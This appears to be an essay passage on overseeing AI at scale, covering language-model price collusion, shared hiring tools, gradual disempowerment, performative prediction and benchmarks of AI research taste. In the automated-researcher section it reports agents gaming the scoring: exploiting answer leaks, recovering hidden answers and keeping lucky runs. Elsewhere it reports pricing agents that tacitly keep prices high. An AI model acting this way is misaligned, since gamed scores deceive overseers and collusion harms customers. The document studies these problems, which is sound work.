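Some organisations already make a rough allowance for the time it takes to review a result. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that the service for unreviewed reports is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. An unreviewed report probably helps maintainers who have time to spare, but it delays more important work for those who don't.

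### Where marginal scores go wrong

A marginal score can mislead when damage begins suddenly. Suppose each task sent to a shared computer service is worth 1, until one task too many crashes the service and destroys everything on it. Every task before the crash adds exactly 1, so past scores can't be used to predict it.

An overseer needs some idea of where the limit is to weigh the risk of another task against its value. Suppose the failure is equally likely to come at any task from the 1,001st to the 2,000th. The 1,001st task then has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying 1,000 tasks' worth of work, so the expected loss is 1, about as much as the task is worth. If the service survives 1,500 tasks, the next task has a one in 500 chance of destroying the work of all 1,500, for an expected loss of 3. The overseer should therefore stop at around 1,000 tasks, while the service still seems to be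 running perfectly.

The opposite problem arises when there is more data than the harm requires. Suppose ten nights of location records are enough to work out where someone lives, and a company holds thirty. Deleting any one night's record protects nobody, so each record's marginal harm is zero, even though the thirty together reveal the address. Parfit's advice to consider the pattern gives a better answer here, but it means judging the collection instead of each record.

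Effects on other people can also be very hard to measure. To detect displacement, Crépon and colleagues had to vary the share of people in the programme across 235 labour markets. An AI developer could copy this design by releasing a system to different shares of users in separate places, but this works only if the effects stay where the system is used. If the users all compete in one worldwide market, the developer has no unaffected city for comparison. Some effects also arrive late. For example, a location record that an overseer approved may become revealing only after someone links it to a record that didn't exist at the time.

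Marginal scores are also accurate only for small changes. Each step towards 500 items of type A was right, but no sequence of such steps would have led a team to the better choice of 3,000 items of type B.

Large changes can also happen by accident when many AI systems act on the same score. Suppose 300 items are in use, with a total value of 2,100, and 1,000 copies of an AI system each consider adding one. Every copy correctly calculates that its item alone would add 3.99. If they all add their items at the same time, their estimates imply a new total of 6,090, but the actual total is −3,900 because each of the 1,300 items is now worth −3. The charge would have prevented this if the copies had acted one after another and recalculated each time, or if the developer had released the items in stages. It can't prevent it when 1,000 copies read the same number at once and none of them knows what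 the others will do.

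## When coordination changes what counts as a good result

The 1,000 copies that all added an item at once had calculated correctly, but nothing coordinated them.

Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, but how many of those pairs can interact depends on how the agents are organized. If the 1,000 agents work in 100 isolated teams of ten, only 4,500 pairs can interact. An overseer who knows how many agents a company runs and how good each one is may still not know whether they work in isolated teams or can all interact.

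### High prices without an agreement

Competition normally keeps prices down because each seller can win customers by undercutting the others. But a seller who expects rivals to retaliate may not cut prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can reach high prices this way without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which tries different actions and estimates the long-run reward from each. They learned to punish price cuts with a period of low prices, then gradually return to high ones.

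Q-learning programs need long and costly training before they can set prices well. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in language models, which need no extra training. In their experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and a separate model sets each firm's price for 300 rounds. Each model receives both firms' recent prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous round. It is instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of cooperating, and the models can't message each other.

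The first experiments used GPT-4. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the main one with GPT-5.2, and the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79. Firms that considered only the current round would both charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The experiment's demand formula shows why a patient firm might not undercut its rival:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Units customers buy |
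|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 73 |
| 1.65 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 19.7 | 84 |

If both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.65, it gains about 7 in that round. But if the other firm responds and both end up at 1.47, the first firm loses about 11 in every later round.

An overseer who looked at a single price would have little reason to object, because each price is a sensible response to the rival's recent prices. The harm to customers comes from how the two agents respond to each other. The agents' notes rarely reveal this either. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans mentioned a price war, mostly as something to avoid. Yet when Fish and colleagues inserted one of these sentences into an agent's notes, the agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039.

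The researchers also compared two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should protect profits, and the other included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. Two agents with the first set earned more than two agents with the second, but when an agent with the first set faced one with the second, the agent with the second earned more. Which instructions are better for a seller therefore depends on what its rival uses, and the ranking can reverse even when the number of agents and the speed of the market stay the same.

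*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that how a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model. In the paper's main market, the products are identical and all customers buy from the cheaper firm. Most of the ordinary learning programs tested there eventually charged prices close to cost. Two language models could keep prices high if each set one price every round after seeing the full history of both firms' prices. When each model saw a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the models and their instructions could therefore miss what determines the price.

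These results come from simulated markets with very few sellers, and high prices may be less stable elsewhere. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language model agents raised prices by 22%, three by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. Prices did not stay high when a language model competed against a Q-learning program. But mixing different agents does not reliably prevent high prices. Bichler and colleagues found mixed markets where one agent kept returning to a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, which could keep both firms' prices above cost.

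A current court case concerns a related pattern in which people had the final say. Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City allege that the hotels gave private data on prices and occupancy to a shared program called Rainmaker and followed its room price recommendations about 90% of the time. On 29 July 2026 a US appeals court found their claim plausible, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*. A manager could approve each recommendation as a reasonable price for one room without considering what the hotels were doing together.

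Sellers may also cause this harm unintentionally. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, and it replied that it wouldn't. Several sellers could each receive that assurance, use the model in good faith and still end up with prices that hurt their customers.

### One hiring tool for every firm

Agents can also affect each other by making the same choices. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a more accurate tool can make decisions worse overall when every firm uses it.

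In a simplified version of their model, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Ana is worth 10 to a firm, Ben is worth 6 and Cem is worth 2, but the firms don't know this. A coin toss determines which firm hires first, and the other chooses from the remaining two candidates. Each firm's recruiter either ranks the candidates correctly or overlooks Ana's strengths and ranks them Ben, Cem, Ana. Human recruiters make this mistake 30% of the time, independently of each other. An AI tool makes it 10% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking.

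One of the firms will still hire Ana if only one ranking contains the mistake, so she is left without a job only when both do. That happens 9% of the time with two human recruiters (0.3 × 0.3), but 10% of the time when both firms use the tool.

| Firms using the tool | Chance that nobody hires Ana | Average value to a firm with the tool | Average value to a firm without it | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
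| None | 9% | – | 7.64 | 15.28 |
| One | 3% | 8.28 | 7.48 | 15.76 |
| Both | 10% | 7.60 | – | 15.20 |

Each firm gains by adopting the tool whether or not the other has it, by 0.64 if it adopts first and 0.12 if it adopts second. But once both have it, each does slightly worse than when neither had it. The firms still make two hires, so the amount of work is unchanged, but they have lost the benefit of a second, independent opinion.

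Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers a much wider range of cases. It requires two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list.
- The firm that hires second does better, on average, when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose, even though they would do better with human recruiters.

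The effect isn't universal, and it may often be small. In the example, it occurs only if the tool's error rate is between 9% and 12.5%. Below that range, the shared tool is better than two recruiters, and above it, the second firm prefers to keep its own recruiter. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value per firm falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of how people rank things, sharing a tool has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

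Bad hires can cost more than they produce, though, and Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases in which the shared tool turns a total gain into a loss. They also warn that the effect may be hard to notice because it doesn't require a sudden failure.

### When everyone delegates

The same pattern could affect whole institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society through many small steps rather than a sudden takeover by AI. Their argument has roughly five premises:

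1. The economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation.
2. AI will increasingly replace people in these roles, because organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose both formal control, such as the power of their votes and spending, and the influence that comes from being needed.
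4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.
5. The loss can become impossible to reverse.

People could lose power over decisions even if no AI system disobeys anyone and a sensible overseer approves every act of delegation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Institutions delegate because human deliberation seems slow and expensive. People then lose the ability to do the work, so they can no longer challenge the decisions. They keep their votes and formal authority but have little power.

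A hypothetical country has 100 benefits offices, each of which could save £1 million a year by letting AI decide claims and dismissing its staff. If the AI fails, the country needs experienced staff from at least ten offices to take over. Up to 90 offices can therefore delegate without endangering this backup, which would save £90 million a year. Ten offices would have to agree to keep their staff, though each would prefer the others to do it. Someone who studies a single office can't tell whether it should delegate, because that depends on what the other 99 do.

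Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that such processes would disempower everyone. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that people will still own capital when they no longer earn wages, and that AI systems can invest it for them. The few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and the group is small enough to coordinate. He therefore thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group holding power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of these.

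This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence. It matters less for the value claim, because many decisions that each looked reasonable could also lead to extreme concentration of power. But if misaligned AI is the cause, individual pieces of work may be bad in ways overseers failed to notice, and then the judgement claim fails instead.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might serve them better than they would serve themselves. On that view, we can't judge an institution simply by how many decisions people still make in it.

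In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who fear losing their jobs or influence may organise, protest and change the law. The history of monarchy supports both sides. British ministers still act in the king's name, so formal authority can outlast real power. But kings lost much of their real power in open conflicts rather than unnoticed.

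Another reply, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether institutions serve people as well today as the first premise assumes. If they don't, people have less influence to lose, but they may also have weaker means of correcting mistakes. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence on AI isn't enough to count as permanent disempowerment, and even a serious loss of influence counts only if people have no realistic way to get it back.

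No experiment comparable to those on pricing supports this argument, so it is much weaker evidence against the value claim. It is best treated as describing something that could go wrong, and how likely that is depends on how people respond.

### Judging the whole policy

Perhaps the overseer in each of these cases was answering the wrong question. An amplified overseer could judge the whole policy at the scale at which people will use it, rather than one price, hire or act of delegation. For prices, the overseer would ask whether every shop in the country should set them this way.

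In the earlier notation, the overseer would compare V(q, n, s, c) directly with V(q′, n′, s′, c′). This reply is correct but limited. A rank reversal can't mislead an overseer who knows the value of each complete policy, so the overseer no longer needs the value claim.

The overseer has to judge again whenever the scale or the arrangement changes. Judging whole policies also makes the judgement claim much more demanding, because the overseer needs, among other things, a complete description of the policy.

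In the pricing experiments, such a description includes each agent's model and instructions, what it sees, how often it acts and what its rivals use. A firm with just five yes-or-no choices about its agent can set it up in 32 ways. Two firms then have 528 possible combinations, and ten firms have more than 1.1 billion. Many of these combinations will behave alike, so an overseer doesn't have to study them all, but someone has to find out which choices matter. Firms also keep their methods secret from each other, and nobody chooses the combination as a whole.

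The overseer then has to predict how the policy will work at full scale. The effect in a pilot can be the opposite of the effect at full scale. In the hiring example, a pilot at one firm would find a gain, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's model implies that a firm always gains when it is the only one to adopt a more accurate tool. Trends can mislead too, as the price rises of 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% show, because someone who had tested only two and three agents would have expected even higher prices with four.

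### When deployment changes what the overseer is judging

A policy can also change the world it acts on. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in 2020 and called it performative prediction. A model is performative when its predictions affect the outcomes being predicted. For instance, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that house price estimates on the property website Zillow influence sale prices.

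Let θ be a model and D(θ) the range of cases that occur once people use it. An ordinary test measures the model's errors on cases from before its release. Its performative risk is its average error on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ), for cases z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ appears in both places, changing the model changes the data it is tested on as well as its answers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers train a model on the latest data and release it, which changes the data again. The better of two models on old data can therefore be the worse one after release. A tool that screens job applications might do well in a pilot by favouring detailed examples, which strong applicants tend to include. Once applicants learn this, all of them may have an AI system write detailed examples, and the tool may then be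 worse than one that ignores such examples.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this kind of feedback made economic forecasting impossible. Later scholars, including Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can take its own effects into account. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect delays, so that a forecast of f minutes produces an actual delay of 30 − 0.5f minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes is then accurate, because it produces a delay of 20. A forecast of 10 minutes attracts drivers and produces a delay of 25, while a forecast of 30 puts them off and produces a delay of 15.

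In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved a modern version of this reply. Accurate predictions of social events are always possible and efficient to compute, however much the predictions affect the events. But Perdomo also showed that these predictions are often undesirable. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it forecasts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast can come true, so an overseer who judges only accuracy has no reason to prefer the second.

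Judging a performative policy therefore requires knowing how people would respond to each alternative and deciding which resulting world is better. Data collected before release may contain little information about either.

### When the system changes the overseer

The people a policy changes can include its overseers. Suppose one news assistant gives its users short, dramatic stories and another gives its users long, careful ones. After a year, each group may prefer the assistant it has been using. A satisfaction survey would then favor whichever assistant the company had released.

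Amplification could make this problem worse, because an amplified overseer relies on AI systems for advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models an adviser whose influence over a person can grow with use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that someone can act on values that are truly their own while having a badly distorted view of the facts. A sincere overseer can approve a harmful policy because the system under review supplies the information.

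Good advice is supposed to change people's views, so a change of mind isn't always a distortion. To guard against distortion, overseers can write down before release what would count as success and which results would make them stop. They can also ask people who haven't used the system to judge its effects, or get advice from a system that had no part in the policy. These measures work best for limited releases. If almost everyone uses the same AI systems, it may be hard to find judges whose views those systems haven't influenced, and the few who remain may know too little about the systems to judge them well.

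### Staged release, simulation and limits on rate

Developers can learn about a policy's wider effects by releasing it in stages. This helps most when harm grows gradually and people can still reverse it, but early stages test fewer interactions than their size suggests. If all 1,000 agents can eventually interact, a release to 100 of them covers 4,950 pairs, or about 1% of the total. A release to half the agents leaves about three quarters of the pairs untested.

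A better design is to try full adoption in a few places first. Developers of the hiring tool could give it to both firms in some towns and to neither in others, much as the French study of job seekers varied the share of people who got help. This would measure the effect of sharing the tool, but detecting a small effect requires a large trial. In the example, about 190 hires in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain to a single firm that adopts the tool. Detecting the loss when both firms use it would take about 13,500 pairs of hires in each group.

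Simulation is cheaper, and researchers can use it to test arrangements that don't exist yet. Fish and colleagues could return to any round, change one sentence in an agent's notes and see what happened to its price. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that simulation can also test whether the conditions of their theorem hold for a particular market. But it is hard to make the simulated world realistic enough. Fish and colleagues say that their market leaves out many real-world complexities, and Bichler and colleagues could test only some of the possible ways to set up the agents. If the simulated customers or rivals respond differently from real ones, a larger simulation will make the result more precise without correcting the error.

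Developers or regulators can also limit how often agents act. This gives overseers more time and reduces the damage that agents can do between reviews. Bichler and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether such a limit also lowers prices. The agents that updated every 25 rounds were more competitive, but they also saw different information and gave their answers in a different form.

A limit on how often firms can change prices may not be enough. If both firms can change their prices only once every 25 days, a firm that undercuts its rival keeps its extra profit for 25 days, but the price war that follows also lasts longer. In the earlier example, the firm would gain about 180 in the first 25 days and lose about 285 in each later 25-day period, so a patient firm would still prefer to keep its price high. The limit would give a regulator time to notice, but someone would still have to look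 at both firms together.

Limits on rate also help only if people can act on what they learn. Davidson thinks society can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, because a slow process gives people time to understand it. In the benefits office example, a rule that only five offices may delegate each year would give the country 18 years before the backup was at risk. That time is useful if officials count the offices that still have experienced staff and have the authority to stop the next office from dismissing its own.

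## AI research as a test case: choosing experiments and running them

AI research raises the problems of speed, scale and coordination together. Many agents can run experiments at the same time, copy each other's ideas and produce results faster than people can read them. Oversight also depends on this research. Bootstrapping relies on each generation of AI systems to help oversee the next, so oversight methods have to improve as quickly as the systems do. If AI systems do the research on those methods, people need a way to tell whether it is good.

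Forecasters already divide AI research into experiment throughput and research taste, which is skill in choosing problems and experiments and in reading their results.

### Taste multiplied by throughput

The simplest model multiplies the two:

progress = taste × throughput.

Taste here means the average value of one experiment. If two laboratories each run 100 experiments, one with a taste of 3 makes 300 units of progress and one with a taste of 2 makes 200. The first is ahead whenever both run the same number of experiments, even if discoveries get harder over time, as long as more effort always produces some more progress. In this model, a laboratory can also make up for lower taste by running more experiments. The second laboratory matches the first if it runs 150 experiments for every 100 the first runs.

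AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, separates choosing experiments from running them. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better taste in choosing them gets more value from each one. Faster coding eventually stops helping much because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The forecasters therefore expect taste to drive most of any runaway acceleration. In the extreme case, which they call a taste-only singularity, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's speed-up of research take less time than the last. This happened in 38% of their simulations.

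METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not use separate terms for coding and research taste. The two may lie on a single scale of task size, with fixing a line of code near the small end and choosing a research programme near the large end.

Research can also be divided into three factors: how many experiments a team runs, how much general insight it draws from each result, and how well it chooses what to try (its taste). On this view, people acquire taste by running experiments in a particular field, and their taste goes out of date as the field changes. Throughput therefore affects taste, and simply multiplying the factors leaves out this effect.

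Suppose one researcher gets a value of 2 from every experiment, while another starts at 1 and improves by 0.01 with each experiment. After n experiments, their totals are 2n and about n + 0.005n², which are equal at around n = 200. The first researcher is therefore the better choice for a project of 50 experiments, but the second is better for one of 500. An overseer who compared their first ten experiments would see only that the first researcher had better taste.

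### Measuring the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of research taste separately from coding. The person or AI model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without offering advice. The person or model then chooses the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours in total.

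The eight tasks are secret so that models can't train on the answers, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million from which a small language model will learn best. A fixed program then trains the model and scores it on text that the researcher never sees.

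Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt on each task became the standard. The experts had the same coding agent and budgets as the 20 AI models. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide mostly because there were few tasks and a model's multiplier often differed enormously between them.

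Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether separating the two jobs had held the models back. When Opus 4.8 chose the experiments and wrote the code itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent. The difference could easily be due to chance. This result supports the idea that one agent can choose experiments while another carries them out, at least when someone can describe each experiment completely in words.

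### Three months or fourteen

The best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, measured relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

The two measures can grow at very different rates because good results are hard to improve. In this invented example, everyone's score rises by 0.1 each time computing time doubles:

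| Researcher | Score after 10 hours | After 20 hours | After 40 hours | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 |

Model B's final score is only 9% higher than model A's, but its multiplier is twice as large. If early gains come quickly and later ones slowly, the multiplier will also grow faster as models approach the expert's level, because each small gain in score then saves more computing time. This probably explains part of the difference in TasteVal. Chance may also explain some of it, since the test for acceleration in final scores could have missed a modest change.

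The multiplier is useful to a company that wants to reach a known level of performance sooner, but the final score is more informative if it wants a result that nobody has reached. The results themselves didn't become twice as good, though someone who heard only that "research taste" doubles every three months might expect that they did.

A single multiplier describes a researcher completely only if it is the same for every time budget. The score after t hours would then be S(Tt), where T is the researcher's taste and S is a rising curve that all researchers share, and the researcher with the higher T would be ahead at every t. This model fails if one researcher scores 0.8 after five hours and never improves, while another scores 0.6 after five hours and 1.0 after 40, because which of them has better taste then depends on how long the project lasts.

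Models differ in how long they keep improving their results. In TasteVal, 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 improved their result after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% of runs by GPT-5. A 30-hour test would have missed this difference. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore say that a multiplier applies only to a particular budget, set of tasks, coding agent and group of experts. The multiplier also measures time saved on the same hardware. This may not equal the saving from running more experiments in parallel, because a longer run gives the researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment.

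### Taste or skill at raising a number

TasteVal arguably covers only a small part of research, because it measures how well models raise a known score. To examine originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted or combined existing methods, a few changed part of one, and none contained an invented component. The human experts invented nothing either, so models weren't necessarily less original than people on these tasks. But the results give little evidence of how either would do when a problem needs a new idea.

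For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts knew how the scoring worked.

In almost every run with a hidden score, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often chose public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Designing a good measure is therefore part of research taste, and the ordinary version of TasteVal provides the measure for the researcher.

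People were still better at deciding which results to believe. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, whereas the strongest experts began by repeating the same run to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

TasteVal also gives every researcher a problem to work on. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, a post about another benchmark, calls choosing a problem "strategic taste" and choosing how to approach it "tactical taste". TasteVal measures only tactical taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, but the calculation assumes that strategic taste improves as fast as tactical taste.

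There is some evidence that AI's ability to choose research questions lags behind its ability to design studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers "no", based on early evidence from a separate benchmark, InnovationEval.

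### Nine automated researchers

Anthropic tested AI agents on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in AI oversight. A strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, much as a superhuman system might have to learn from people. The weak model makes mistakes, so the goal is to train the strong model to perform better than the weak one.

The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

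share recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result).

The best possible result comes from training the strong model on correct answers. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best possible result is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap between them.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The copies recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

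The nine agents achieved this only after people gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as studying the strong model's internal activity or changing the weight of different training examples. When nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, including self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these agents still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, but much less than the agents with directions.

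Both groups had the same number of agents and the same model. Their results differed because of how people arranged the work, so coordination affected the outcome, as it did with the shared hiring tool. A ninth version of self-training may be a good idea and still add almost nothing when eight other agents are trying the same thing. An overseer who rated each proposal separately would not see this.

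The results transferred unevenly. These are the scores of the agents' two best methods on new kinds of data:

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method's score of 0.47 on code was still double what people had achieved. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, and they tested only one. The agents may also have found methods that depend on features of the two small models they worked with and the data used.

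The agents also tried to get high scores without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the test questions that revealed the answers, some used the scoring system to recover hidden answers, and some kept the luckiest of many nearly identical runs. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. More throughput made this harder to control, because agents that can submit thousands of attempts have more chances to find a flaw in the scoring.

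### Whether volume can make up for taste

Anthropic suggests that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate" for a lack of taste. Wen and colleagues similarly ask whether research needs taste or just diversity. In the simple model, volume can always compensate, because running ten times as many experiments exactly offsets having a tenth of the taste.

The experiment doesn't show why the agents won. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, compared with the agents' 800. They also stayed with four existing methods. The agents may have won because they tried more ideas, because their ideas were better, or because people had already chosen the problem, the score and the starting directions. Separating these explanations would require giving people and agents the same number of experiments.

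Producing more ideas can help when only the best one matters. Suppose a careful researcher's ideas each have a 30% chance of success, but they are all versions of one approach and succeed or fail together. A less careful researcher's ideas each have only a 10% chance, but they are independent.

| Ideas tried | Careful researcher's chance of a success | Less careful researcher's chance |
|---|---|---|
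| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | 30% | 88% |

This rank reversal contradicts the simple model. The careful researcher has more successful ideas on average at every level of throughput, but repeated successes with one approach add little. Diversity matters here because an idea's value depends on which others the team has tried.

In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. The agents made much less progress this way than when they developed ideas as they went, which let them run a small test first and drop whatever failed. The ideas in the pool clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. These observations were informal, but they suggest that the agents needed quick feedback to benefit from having many ideas.

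Volume also makes a high score less convincing. Suppose the variants of a method all average 70%, and luck typically shifts each test result by about 1.5 percentage points. The best of ten variants will score about 72%, and the best of 1,000 about 75%. A better method that averages 73% would beat the best of the ten about two times in three, but the best of the 1,000 only about one time in eight. The score needed to show a real improvement therefore rises with the number of attempts.

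Researchers can correct for luck by testing the leading methods again on new data. The lucky variants will then mostly fall back to 70%, and the better method will stand out. This is easy for a task like Anthropic's, where a computer can calculate as many scores as needed. Retesting doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing, because a method that exploits a flaw in the score will do well every time.

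### Judging research that has no score

Much research on AI safety has no such score. For example, a study might forecast how future systems could deceive people, but nobody can yet check the forecast. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can at least predict which research proposals experienced people would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and gave them scores at least two points apart.

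Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results were within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one followed it, despite instructions not to.

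The human figure also needs to be read with care, because agreement between researchers depended on how the comparisons were filtered. Before discussion or any filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, and 77% in the final test, which also required a large difference in scores.

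In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that people could discuss and revise their judgements while the models couldn't. The person who replied agreed, but argued that letting a model reason for longer is the fairer way to give it more help. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. Having several models discuss the proposals would show whether discussion also helps them.

All these figures measure agreement, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared proposals that models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches and expected success. However, a good idea that nobody else had would score badly by this standard.

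Set side by side, the three main studies show a large difference between work with a clear score and work without one:

| Study | What counts as good | People | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Reaching a score with little computing time | 1 (by definition) | 2.3 |
| Automated researchers | Share of the performance gap recovered | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| TASTE | Agreement with experienced researchers | 77% | 60% |

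The tasks and most of the models differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But Opus 4.6, which recovered 0.97 of the gap in Anthropic's experiment, was among the models that did no better than chance at judging proposals. Being good at finding improvements when each attempt gets a score doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement about which studies are worth doing.

This weakness wastes more time as the number of proposals grows. In Baig and colleagues' process, four people spent a combined total of about 40 minutes on each proposal, including discussion. At that rate, judging 1,000 proposals would take about 670 person-hours, and most of the comparisons would still be unreliable, because fewer than a fifth came from researchers with strong confidence. These overseers lack both time and a settled view of what is good, so hiring more of them would solve only part of the problem.

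Suppose a laboratory picks one of 1,024 proposals by a knockout contest, comparing them in pairs until one remains. The best proposal has to win ten comparisons. If the judge is right in 77% of comparisons, the best proposal wins the contest 7% of the time. If the judge is right in 60%, that falls to 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for a random draw. The contest might still select a good proposal that isn't the best, and several independent judges would do better than one. Machine-checked proofs need no such contest, because the checker can accept every correct proof.

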